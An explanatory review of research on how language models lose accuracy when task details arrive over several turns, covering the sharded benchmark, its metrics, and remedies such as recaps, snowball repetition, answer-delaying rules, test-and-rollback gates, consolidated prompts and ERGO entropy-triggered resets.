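# Remedies for language models that lose track over several turns: reminders, consolidated prompts, history management and training

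## How models lose track across turns, and how recovery is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by continuing the text they receive. Each time a user sends a message in a chat, the software gives the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's own replies. Users therefore don't have to state the whole task at the start, and many open with a rough request and add details as they think of them.

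A request is underspecified when it leaves out information that the task needs. When the missing information arrives in later messages, models fail at tasks that they otherwise solve almost every time, even though by the last message their input contains everything that a complete first message would have contained. This drop is usually called "lost in conversation". Researchers have tried to reverse it with reminders, merged prompts, changes to what the model sees of the conversation, and further training. Judging these remedies requires a controlled measurement of the loss and a common scale for how much of it each remedy recovers.

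### Cutting a task into shards

Most of this work goes back to one experiment in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026). The paper won an Outstanding Paper award from ICLR (2026), a large machine-learning conference. The researchers took problems from existing benchmarks (collections of test problems with known answers) and cut each one into small pieces called shards.

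One of the problems comes from GSM8K, a set of elementary-school word problems. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. How long will it take? Eight snowballs melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and the answer is 5 hours.

The sharded version has five pieces. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others add that his opponent is his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that has received everything except the melting rate can divide 60 by 20 and answer 3 hours. When the melting rate arrives in the last piece, the model has to discard a worked solution that is already in the conversation.

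An LLM first cut each problem into segments and rephrased them as shards. The first shard had to state the general aim, each later shard had to add one fact, and the later shards had to make sense in any order. The team dropped any problem that yielded fewer than three segments. They then ran each remaining problem ten times in its original wording, ten times with the shards joined, and ten times with the shards shuffled and joined. They kept a problem only if both joined versions scored at least 80% as high as the original. People then reviewed and edited the remaining problems.

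The main comparison has three conditions. In FULL, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In CONCAT, it gets all the shards in one message, as a bullet list. In SHARDED, it gets at most one shard per turn. CONCAT is a control for any damage done by cutting up and rewording the instruction. If a model does well on FULL and CONCAT but badly on SHARDED, the rewording did not cause the drop.

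In the SHARDED condition, a small model (GPT-4o-mini) simulates the user. Given all the shards and the conversation so far, it picks the shard that fits best, such as one the last reply asked about, and rephrases it lightly. GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply into one of seven kinds, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt, and extracts any answer. The model under test gets no warning that the information will come in parts. The team inspected simulated conversations manually and judged about 98% to be valid. The simulated user always supplies all the information eventually and never changes the request, so the team thinks real conversations probably go worse.

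The benchmark's scorer grades every answer attempt in a conversation, ends the conversation as soon as one is correct, and records the best attempt's score. With five shards, a model gets up to five tries, compared with one in FULL or CONCAT. Lucky guesses count, as do answers the model memorised from a public benchmark during training. SHARDED still scores far below FULL and CONCAT, even though this scoring method favours it.

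### The size of the loss

The team tested 15 models from eight families, from the small Llama 3.1 8B up to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools ("actions"), captioning tables, solving GSM8K problems, and summarizing about twenty documents with citations. The tasks had 600 instructions in total, according to Laban and Hayashi's 2025 preprint of the same paper. The team ran each instruction ten times for every model and condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

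Every model scored lower on SHARDED than on FULL, on every task. GPT-4o was fairly typical:

| GPT-4o, score out of 100 | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Fall from FULL to SHARDED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 | 31% |
| Database | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 | 55% |
| Actions | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 | 32% |
| Table captions | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 | 51% |
| Math | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 | 28% |
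| Summary | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 | 56% |

Scores fell by an average of 39% across all models and tasks. This figure averages the relative drops, like those in the last column, so a drop from 24 to 11 on summaries counts for more than a drop from 94 to 68 on math. In absolute terms, GPT-4o's average score over the six tasks fell by about 28 points.

CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. This is partly because the filter on the shards removed problems on which the joined version did badly, to ensure that the remaining problems had shards carrying the necessary information. The smallest models lost the most from rewording alone. Llama 3.1 8B kept 91.6% of its FULL score on CONCAT, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing.

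Stronger models did not keep much more of their FULL score in SHARDED than weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%, although this comparison slightly favors weak models because their scores have less room to fall. The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, even though they generate long intermediate working before they answer.

Laban and colleagues also tested a seventh task, translation, and saw no drop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated ten-sentence German documents into English, with two new sentences arriving each turn. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, GPT-4o scored 35.9 in FULL, 38.5 in CONCAT and 40.9 in SHARDED, while GPT-4o-mini's three scores stayed within two points of each other. A model can translate the third and fourth sentences without changing its translation of the first two. In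 the snowball problem, by contrast, the detail that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. So several turns do no harm in themselves, at least in conversations this short. The team expects performance to drop when a task asks for generated content, has at least about three separate requirements, and has a solution that each new requirement can overturn.

### Average score, aptitude and unreliability

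A single average hides whether a model has become worse at a task or merely erratic. To separate the two, the team used the ten runs of each instruction. With scores S₁ to S_N from N runs, they defined:

- Average performance: P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N
- Aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- Unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Suppose a model is given the snowball problem in shards ten times. Its final answer is 5 hours, which is correct, in six runs and 3 hours in the other four. If correct runs score 100 and wrong ones score 0, P is 60 and both A and U are 100, which means the model can solve the problem but not reliably.

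The corpus figures are averages of A and U over all instructions. An example from the paper shows that the same average score can reflect either lower aptitude or higher unreliability. A model averages 90 on ten instructions in FULL because it always solves nine and never solves the tenth, so its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 0. In SHARDED its average falls to 60. The model may now always solve six instructions and never the other four, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it may solve nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten, which gives an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, unreliability is roughly the share of instructions on which the outcome varies by chance from run to run.

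The measured result is much closer to the second pattern. From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to about 50. The more capable models were also more reliable in FULL, but this relation disappeared in SHARDED. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unreliability rose from 13 points to 50, which was no better than that of much less capable models.

Delivering an instruction in just two parts was enough to make GPT-4o much less reliable. Researchers split each of 31 instructions into between one and eight shards, changing only the number of shards. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with one shard, 49 with two and 71 with eight. All 31 instructions were complicated, chosen because they could fill eight shards, so splitting a simpler request in two may well do less harm.

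Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model picks among likely next words, doesn't fix the unreliability either. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 in FULL but stayed around 30 in SHARDED, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Hosted models are not perfectly repeatable at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Repeating the earlier requirements during the conversation recovered part of the loss, and the team advises users to start a new chat with everything in one message.

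### Four suspected causes

Laban and colleagues searched their logs for what distinguished the bad conversations from the good ones, and came away with four suspects.

Early answers were the first suspected cause. On code and math, the two tasks where models varied in when they first attempted an answer, average scores rose steadily from 30.9 when the first attempt came in the opening fifth of the conversation to 64.4 when it came in the final fifth. An answer given from partial information, like the 3 hours in the snowball problem, relies on guesses about the rest, and those guesses stay in the conversation. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4 when its first attempt came in the fourth fifth but only 50.2 when it came in the last.

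Models also rely on their earlier attempts. Successive answers got longer, and final answers in SHARDED were 20% to 300% longer than single-turn answers to the same tasks. Even correct Python programs averaged 850 characters in SHARDED, compared with 668 in FULL, which is consistent with a model patching its old draft when it should start again.

The evidence that models neglect middle turns comes only from the summary task, because its citations show which documents a summary drew on. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, 13% to documents from the first, and 8% each to documents from the second and third.

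Of the suspected causes, verbosity has the smallest effect. The team sorted the ten runs of each instruction by average reply length. The fifth with the shortest replies scored 40.7, and the fifth with the longest scored 35.6. The difference was larger on code, at 55.3 against 42.5, but on actions the shortest replies did worst.

These are all correlations within simulated conversations. The verbosity comparison is the best controlled, because it compares runs of the same model on the same instruction. The timing comparison pools different instructions, so an easy or clearly worded problem may both delay the first attempt and raise the score. A model that waits until the last turn has also received nearly all the information by then, which helps whatever the mechanism.

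*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the second suspected cause, the model's own earlier replies. The study took 2,973 finished SHARDED conversations, kept the user's messages, and replaced every model reply before the final one with the word "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote its final answer again. Scores rose from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1, a smaller gain than we would expect if old replies were the main problem.

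The small average gain combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by .223 on actions but fell by .133 on code, perhaps because a partly correct program is worth keeping. On tasks scored as right or wrong, the edit turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures, although some of each would probably have changed on a rerun without the edit. The length of the replies does not seem to explain the effect. On a subset of 264 conversations, filler as long as the original replies gave almost the same gain as one-word filler (.068 against .069). A model's earlier replies therefore hurt in some conversations and help in others, and removing them all recovers only a modest part of the average loss. The test also leaves the user's messages unchanged, whereas a real user would have reacted to the different replies.

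### Newer models

The 15 models in the main experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the drop was 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's February 2026 news item *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. The Decoder describes the new figure as the drop from CONCAT to SHARDED, while the original 39% was the drop from FULL to SHARDED. Measured from CONCAT, the original drop would have been about 36%, so the true improvement may be closer to three percentage points than six.

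Microsoft has released the test code in a repository, *Lost in Conversation* (2026), so outside groups can repeat the measurement. The September 2026 study by Li and colleagues is the fullest later retest. It covers all six tasks, with 627 instructions, and scores only the final answer, so SHARDED no longer gets extra tries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between FULL and SHARDED was .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, .164 for Grok 4.5, .193 for GPT-4o, .211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and .224 for Qwen3-14B.

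In Li and colleagues' study, Luna lost 14 points and GPT-4o lost 19, so the newer OpenAI model lost about 30% less than the older one. This is an improvement, though a 14-point loss is still large. Comparing Luna's loss with the 28 points GPT-4o lost in the original experiment would overstate the improvement, since GPT-4o also lost less in the new study, despite the stricter scoring. Li and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, capped replies at 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and drew their code problems from one benchmark instead of two, and any of these choices could have changed the gap.

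*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer models on an easier version of the task, which spread the details over an opening message and two later ones and scored only the last turn. GPT-5.5 fell from 99 to 96 on GSM8K (school arithmetic), from 80 to 76 on a database task, from 86 to 80 on software repair and from 65 to 46 on web-style search. For a model of this class, gradual disclosure is close to a solved problem in school arithmetic but not in search, although the size of the search drop is uncertain because the test had 100 questions. GPT-5.5's arithmetic score fell much further, to 80.5, when the simulated user also revised details and switched tasks during the conversation.

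### How much of the loss a remedy recovers

Studies of remedies report their results in several ways, and the choice can make the same result look modest or impressive. The most useful figure for comparing them is the recovery rate, the share of the single-turn to multi-turn gap that a remedy closes:

recovery rate = (treated SHARDED − untreated SHARDED) / (single-turn − untreated SHARDED)

A recovery rate of 0% means the remedy had no effect, and 100% means the model does as well over the conversation as it does with a single message. The single-turn score can be either FULL or CONCAT, and the recovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing which was used.

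Take GPT-4o on the four right-or-wrong tasks in the table above. It averages 93.0 in FULL, 90.9 in CONCAT and 59.1 in SHARDED. Now imagine a remedy that lifts the SHARDED score to 75.0:

| Measure | Calculation | With the remedy | With no remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative gain | 15.9 / 59.1 | 27% | 0% |
| SHARDED-to-CONCAT ratio | 75.0 / 90.9 | 83% | 65% |
| Recovery rate, CONCAT as ceiling | 15.9 / 31.8 | 50% | 0% |
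| Recovery rate, FULL as ceiling | 15.9 / 33.9 | 47% | 0% |

The ratio looks best because it is already 65% before any remedy is applied. A reader who sees "83% of single-turn performance" could easily miss that half the loss remains.

Relative gain has a different defect, because the same improvement in points counts for more when the starting score is low. *Found in Conversation* (2026), a study of training, raised Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7 to 71.7 in SHARDED, a relative gain of 60%. GPT-4o starts at 59.1 on the four tasks above, and a 60% gain would put it above its FULL score, so even a perfect remedy could not produce one. *Found in Conversation* itself reports the ratio of SHARDED to CONCAT scores, which it calls "single-turn attainment".

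Training can also change the single-turn score used as the ceiling. *Found in Conversation* reports its ratio against CONCAT accuracy measured both before and after training. For Llama 3.2 3B, the ratio against the post-training score exceeds 100% because the model's CONCAT accuracy fell. A remedy can therefore appear to close the gap partly by making single-turn answers worse, so the untreated model's score is the safer ceiling.

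The recovery rate becomes erratic when the gap is small. GPT-5.5's loss of 3 points on GSM8K is six problems out of the 200 that Tack and colleagues used, so one problem more or less shifts the rate by 17 percentage points. The rate is also hard to compare between studies that score answers differently. A study that counts the best of several attempts starts from a higher SHARDED score than one that grades only the last answer, so the same remedy can have a different recovery rate in each.

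## Simulations of reminders inside the same conversation

The easiest remedies to apply add text to the conversation and leave the model unchanged. The added text can repeat what the user has asked for, or include a notice that more details are coming or an instruction to delay answering. Software between the user and the model can add this text automatically. Laban and colleagues tested whether doing so would make up for the model's weakness over several turns, using two kinds of repetition they called recap and snowball.

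### What recap and snowball add

In the SHARDED version of Jay's problem, the model gets five messages and replies to each. Recap keeps this exchange and adds a sixth message, which says that the model's earlier solutions were wrong, lists all five pieces of the problem and asks for another try.

Snowball changes every message after the first, so that each one repeats everything the user has already said before adding something new. (The name describes the growing message and has nothing to do with Jay.) By the fifth turn, the user's message looks roughly like this:

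> Just to reiterate:
> - how long until Jay is ready for the fight
> - it's against his sister
> - he makes 20 an hour
> - he wants 60
>
> Also, 2 of them melt every 15 minutes.

The model's earlier replies stay in the conversation under both methods, including any that gave the answer as 3 hours.

Snowball's repetition grows quickly with the number of shards. An instruction with n shards takes n statements in SHARDED, 2n with recap and n(n+1)/2 with snowball. Jay's problem has five shards, so it takes 5, 10 and 15 statements respectively. The repetition hardly matters when each shard is a single sentence, but in the summary task, where each of ten shards holds two documents, snowball would send the model 110 documents instead of 20. The team ran recap and snowball only on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers (code, database, actions and math).

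### How much repetition recovers

These are the averages over the four tasks, with ten runs of every instruction. The recovery rates use FULL as the ceiling.

| | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Recap | Snowball | Recovery, recap | Recovery, snowball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 44% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 | 52% | 18% |

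Recap closes about half the gap, and snowball closes between a fifth and a third. With CONCAT as the ceiling, the shares are slightly higher, at 47% and 55% for recap and 34% and 19% for snowball.

Laban and colleagues say that snowball reduces the loss from FULL to SHARDED by 15–20%. That matches the 18% reduction for GPT-4o but not the 31% reduction for GPT-4o-mini. It doesn't match the relative gains over the SHARDED score either, which are 10% for GPT-4o and 23% for GPT-4o-mini. I would trust the scores in the table over the summary.

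*ERGO* (2025), a paper about resetting conversations, reports a second set of averages. Its scores are lower throughout, but its recovery rates are close to those in the first set: 45% and 54% for recap, and 33% and 22% for snowball, with GPT-4o-mini first in each pair. Laban's team never released results for each task, as *SeDT* (2026), a paper on another remedy, points out. Those results would show whether repetition helps more with code than with arithmetic.

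In the snowball simulation, the last message contains every requirement, much as a CONCAT prompt does. GPT-4o scores 90.9 when it gets such a list at the start of a conversation but 65.3 when the list comes at the end, even though the snowball condition gives it several attempts. Forgetting the requirements can't be the whole problem, because the user has just repeated them. Something in the earlier exchange still makes the answer worse.

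### Why recap's score is too favorable

Recap does better than snowball partly because the test gives it three advantages. The first is that the end of the conversation is known in advance. A system that adds recaps automatically can't tell which of the user's messages will be the last, and if it recaps after every message, it does nearly the same thing as snowball.

Recap also includes a notice that the model's earlier answers were wrong, which comes from the benchmark's scorer, which has the correct answer. A user can sometimes supply the same information, for instance when a program crashes, but a user who doesn't know how long Jay needs has no obvious reason to reject 3 hours. The notice gives the model a reason to abandon its draft, which snowball does not. Nobody has tested how much of recap's lead comes from the notice alone.

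Finally, recap gives the model one more attempt. The team added one turn to finished SHARDED conversations, whereas it had to simulate the snowball conversations from scratch. Because a conversation's score is that of its best attempt, the extra turn can raise the score but never lower it.

The same list of requirements helps much less at the end of a failed conversation than in a new one. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of its SHARDED runs, and recap raised the average by 17.5 points, so it corrected about 43% of the failures. For GPT-4o-mini, it corrected about a third. GPT-4o fails on only 9.1% of CONCAT prompts. Even if all of those failures were among the cases that SHARDED got wrong, a CONCAT prompt in a new conversation would have solved at least 78% of those cases.

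A person who notices a bad answer can still realistically do Recap by hand, by pointing out the problem and restating all the requirements. These results suggest that this will often work, but they don't support expecting the same gain from software that has to act before anyone has noticed a mistake.

### Repetition when the system searches documents

Many chat systems search a collection of documents before each reply and give the model what they find. Handa and Azad (2026) repeated the recap and snowball tests on such systems in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* They used three models (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and seven search methods, on questions that require combining several facts. One question is who married a man who starred in *Marcus Welby, M.D.* In the sharded version, the user first asks who married someone, then says that the husband starred in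 something, and finally names the show.

Repetition now affects the search as well as the model. In the main version of the test, the system searches using only the user's latest message, so the last query in a SHARDED conversation may contain the name of the show but nothing about a marriage. A recap puts the whole question into the query.

Recap recovered 92–123% of the gap between FULL and SHARDED with three of the search methods, but only 7–39% with the other four. The three successful methods all use a language model to pick out names or keywords before searching, which makes them less sensitive to how the user phrases the question. For the other four, rewording the question as a list of shards lowers F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 7 to 12 points, even when the list arrives in a single message. That is most or all of what they lose in SHARDED, and recap recovers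 little of it because it repeats the shards in the same wording.

The rates near and above 100% need some caution because the gaps behind them are small, about 4 to 7 points when averaged over ten models, so small changes in score move the rate a lot. Recap also gets extra attempts, because Handa and Azad kept the best-attempt scoring. Even so, the contrast between the search methods is large and closely follows their losses from rewording. For a system that searches documents, a recap is a reasonable fix if the search copes well with rephrased questions. Like Laban's team, Handa and Azad consider snowball the more practical of the two methods because it doesn't depend on knowing when the conversation will end.

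### A warning and a lower temperature

Developers can also put an instruction in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation starts. Laban and colleagues added one sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt, telling the model that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification.

With the warning, GPT-4o's average over the four tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2, a recovery rate of 3%. The warning clearly changed what the model did: scores rose from 61.3 to 68.0 on code, from 42.3 to 45.2 on database and from 67.9 to 68.7 on math, but fell from 65.0 to 59.0 on actions.

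The simulation may undervalue clarifying questions. Since the simulated user reveals every shard anyway, a good question can change the order of the information but not the amount. It mainly helps by keeping the model from committing to an answer in the meantime. A real user, by contrast, might never mention a detail like the melting snowballs unless the model asked.

Lowering the temperature is even simpler, but it addresses only the variation between runs. The team tested it on ten instructions from each of the four tasks, with 20 runs per setting. When they lowered GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 and left the simulated user's at 1, unreliability in SHARDED fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, a smaller improvement than in FULL.

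Setting GPT-4o-mini's temperature to zero did not reduce its unreliability in SHARDED, which went from 49.8 to 51.0. Unreliability fell to 30.5 only when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A developer can control the model's temperature, but real users will still vary their phrasing.

### Rules and judges that hold answers back

A stricter instruction might work better than a warning, since early answers are one of the suspected causes of the loss. *Found in Conversation*, the study of training from the previous section, compared its method with four ways of making an untrained model wait:

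- **Rule:** The system prompt says that information will arrive gradually. It forbids the model to guess values or calculate a final answer while any are missing, and tells it to answer as soon as it has them all.
- **Self-check:** The model must begin each reply by declaring whether it is ready to answer. The scorer ignores replies that begin with a no.
- **External judge:** Before each reply, GPT-4o-mini decides whether the conversation contains enough information. The model may attempt an answer only if the judge says yes.
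- **Self-judge:** The same procedure, with the model under test as its own judge in a separate pass.

The researchers tried all four on the GSM8K math task with five fairly small models. The table gives accuracy in percent, and all rows except the last are for SHARDED conversations.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 2 13B | Phi-4 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 39.2 | 44.7 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
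| Rule | 29.4 | 31.3 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| Self-check | 27.2 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 56.1 | 68.2 |
| External judge | 28.5 | 36.8 | 45.6 | 37.9 | 42.5 |
| Self-judge | 30.7 | 4.4 | 37.7 | 30.0 | 63.0 |
| CONCAT, no remedy | 60.2 | 71.5 | 85.0 | 82.2 | 89.4 |

Fifteen of the 20 combinations made the model worse. The two largest models had the best results. The rule recovered 25% of OLMo's gap and the self-check recovered 25% of Phi-4's, both with CONCAT as the ceiling. The external judge lowered every model's score by 8 to 19 points.

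One likely reason is that the models waited too long to answer. Even with no remedy, 5% to 22% of conversations ended without an answer attempt after the user had revealed everything, and the scorer counts those as failures. Instructions to wait could easily make this more common. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 4.4 as its own judge is hard to explain unless the judge almost always returned "no".

A judge can also let the model answer too early. After four of the five pieces of Jay's problem, the request already looks complete, so even a careful judge would allow the answer "3 hours". No rule about waiting for complete information can prevent this error.

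The scoring also works against these methods, because a model that waits to answer gives up some of the unpenalized attempts that SHARDED allows. Outside a benchmark, a confident wrong answer has consequences, and a user may prefer a model that waits. Even so, the external judge's scores are low enough to make it a poor choice on almost any view. The rule and the self-check seem worth trying on stronger models, given the results for OLMo and Phi-4. The five models here date from 2024, and none is close to the current frontier.

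### Checking the work instead of repeating the request

In programming, software can run the model's code after each turn to check whether it still works. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of check with a reminder in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*. Unlike SHARDED conversations, theirs start with a complete task. Later messages ask for changes, which can break something that already worked. Programmers call this a regression.

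The team used the same sequence of eight requests for each of 542 short Python tasks. The model first writes a function, then has to add checks for invalid input, accept numbers written as text, store past results for reuse, add a new feature, reorganize the code into a class, keep a log with usage statistics, and make the algorithm faster. After every turn, the team ran the original task's tests, changing only how they called the code once it had become a class.

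All six models passed a smaller share of tests at the end than at the start. GPT-4o fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, DeepSeek-V3 from 87.6% to 75.8% and Llama 3.1 8B from 76.1% to 31.6%. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of tasks lost behavior that had been correct. Even among tasks where the first version passed every test, between 46% and 82% ended with at least one failure.

For five of the six models, the largest drop came at the second or third turn, when the user asked for input checks or more flexible inputs. Four of the researchers classified 384 failures by hand. They attributed 56% to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, and only 21% to the model losing track of an earlier requirement. The most common single error, at 29%, was a new check that rejected valid input, such as an empty list that the original task allowed.

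If these labels are right, reminders address the smaller part of the problem. Ma and colleagues tested this with three remedies on DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, a version of snowball, they put a one-line summary of each earlier change before every new request, under a heading that marked all the changes as still in effect.

The second remedy was a test-and-rollback gate. After each turn, the software ran the tests. If a smaller share passed than on the previous turn and an earlier passing version existed, the software rejected the new code. It then sent the model the number of failed tests and the last passing version, with an instruction to make the requested change to that version instead. The model got one retry, and the software kept the result if it passed at least as many tests as the rejected code. The third remedy combined the reminder and the gate.

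| | Tests passed, turn 1 | Tests passed, turn 8 | Drop in points | Tasks with a regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, no remedy | 87.6% | 75.8% | 11.8 | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reminder | 91.2% | 80.1% | 11.1 | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, gate | 91.1% | 87.9% | 3.2 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, both | 90.5% | 87.0% | 3.5 | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no remedy | 76.1% | 31.6% | 44.5 | 72.9% |
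| Llama 3.1 8B, reminder | 76.1% | 35.8% | 40.3 | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gate | 76.1% | 47.3% | 28.8 | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 76.1% | 42.3% | 33.8 | 59.4% |

The gate removed 73% of DeepSeek's drop and 35% of Llama's, while the reminder removed 6% and 9%. Comparing only the final scores would make the reminder look better for DeepSeek, because the run without a remedy started 3.6 points lower. No remedy was active at the first turn, and the team attributes that starting difference to DeepSeek's service not giving repeatable output. Each task was run only once, so differences of a few points in this table may be due to chance.

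Adding the reminder to the gate didn't help either model, and Llama finished 5 points lower with both than with the gate alone. Llama also needed more corrections, triggering the gate 2.3 times per task compared with 1.1 for DeepSeek.

It makes sense that a check would work better here than restating the requirements. The reminder about the second turn included an explicit instruction to keep accepting inputs that had been valid, yet wrongly rejecting valid input was the most common error in the conversations without a remedy. Stating a requirement doesn't guarantee that new code will meet it. The gate catches the failure and lets the model build on working code instead of the faulty draft.

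The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the reminder. In the team's worked example, the reminder before the fourth turn covers the second and third turns but leaves out the original task, whose tests decide the score. A fuller reminder might have done better. The gate selects code using the same tests that later grade it, so some of its gain comes from keeping the better of two attempts. Those tests also don't check whether the model made the latest change, so a retry that ignored the request to store past results and returned the old code would pass the gate. A developer using such a gate would need to keep the old tests and write new ones for each request.

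The gate also needs a last working version to return to. Ma and colleagues' conversations usually have one, because the first request is complete and most first drafts pass. A SHARDED conversation often doesn't, because every early draft relies on guesses about what the user hasn't said yet. Jay's problem has no useful test either, because checking the answer of 3 hours would require already knowing that the correct answer is 5.

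## Simulations of consolidated prompts and fresh starts

Restating the requirements leaves the old conversation in place, including its wrong answers. A user can also merge the requirements into one complete prompt, or remove the old conversation from the model's input. These three acts have different effects, though people tend to call them all "starting over".

Suppose Jay's five facts have arrived one at a time and the model has wrongly answered 3 hours. A recap merges the facts but leaves the wrong answer in the model's input. Software could instead delete the model's replies and keep the five messages, which removes the mistake without merging the facts. Pasting the five facts into a new chat both merges them and removes the mistake.

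Telling a model to forget the conversation differs from a fresh start because the history stays in its input. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), which studies how models answer after a user has pressed false claims on them, includes a condition in which the last message begins "Reset the conversation" but the whole history remains. A separate condition rebuilds the input without the false claims.

### From the CONCAT score to the advice to start again

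Laban and colleagues advise users to try again in a new chat if time allows, because results vary so much between runs that a second conversation with the same information often goes better. Before retrying, they suggest asking the model to merge everything the user has said into one instruction, then starting the new conversation with that instruction.

The argument for consolidating prompts is based on the CONCAT score. Models keep about 95% of their FULL score when they receive all the shards in one list, but only about 60% when they receive them over several turns. Moving the same information into one message in a new chat should therefore recover most of the loss.

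That follows only if the merged prompt is as good as the CONCAT list. The list consists of the benchmark's own shards, which people reviewed and a filter tested. It omits nothing and includes none of the model's guesses. A model that has just answered "3 hours" would have to write its list from a conversation that contains its own mistake.

How much a summary omits depends heavily on the length of the conversation. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) hid 20 project constraints in an 88-turn conversation. After one summary, 91% were still correct and the rest partly correct. After a third round of work and summarizing, 46% were correct.

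In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested much longer inputs, of about 100,000 tokens. Summaries kept on average only 17% of side constraints, such as an instruction not to delete emails without approval. With inputs of 10,000 tokens, the best methods kept about 90% in one of the datasets. Most SHARDED conversations fit within 8,000 tokens, so the 17% figure applies mainly to long sessions. A separate step that extracted the constraints and attached them to the summary kept over 90% even at full length, which suggests that it helps to ask for a list of requirements as well as a summary.

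Summaries seem to contradict constraints less often than they omit them. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), a model checked summaries against 269 constraints that people had confirmed were still in force, and found that the summaries contradicted only three.

### ERGO: resetting when the model becomes uncertain

A user has to notice a problem before starting again. *ERGO* automates that decision, using the model's own uncertainty as a sign of confusion. It works in four steps:

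1. For each token it writes, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. ERGO calculates the entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, and averages it over the reply. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely (using natural logarithms).
2. ERGO subtracts the previous reply's average. If the rise exceeds a threshold, it triggers a reset.
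3. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt, without seeing its own replies.
4. A new instance of the model, with no history, answers the prompt. The conversation continues from that prompt and answer.

The researchers set each model's reset threshold at a percentile of its entropy rises on about 80 shards from GSM8K problems outside the test set. They matched the percentile to the model's single-turn aptitude on GSM8K, reasoning that a capable model is rarely confused and should rarely reset. GPT-4.1's aptitude is about 90%, so its threshold is the 90th percentile, a rise of 0.2. Llama 3.1 8B has a much lower threshold of 0.03. Of four thresholds tested on that model, 0.03 did best, and resetting at any rise did no better despite using more resets.

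The main test covered five models and five of Laban's six tasks, leaving out summaries. It used 100 questions per task (50 for table captions) and three runs of each. The researchers did not rerun the untreated conditions but copied the scores from Laban's experiment. They also call their ceiling FULL, although it is what Laban's team calls CONCAT. These are the averages over the five tasks:

| | CONCAT | SHARDED | ERGO | Recovery, CONCAT as ceiling | Recovery, FULL as ceiling | Shards per reset |
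| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 93% | 85% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.4 | 74.1 | 82% | 72% | 51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.6 | 56.2 | 77.0 | 76% | 70% | 38 |
| Phi-4 | 64.6 | 36.4 | 59.2 | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 28.8 | 50.9 | 128% | 102% | 5 |

(The paper gives GPT-4o an average of 75.6, but its task scores average 74.1.)

ERGO's headline gain of 56.6% is relative to the SHARDED scores. So are the 24.7% rise in aptitude and the 35.3% fall in unreliability.

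The resets can't explain all of these gains. GPT-4o reset once every 51 shards, and a question has about six, so at most 12% of its conversations contained a reset. Even if every reset had turned a complete failure into a perfect answer, its average would have risen by only 12 points, but it rose by 23. The gains for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini also exceed what their resets could produce. Some other difference from Laban's experiment must have raised the scores, and copying the baseline makes it impossible to separate that difference from the effect of resetting. Phi-4 and Llama reset about once per question, so resets could account for their gains.

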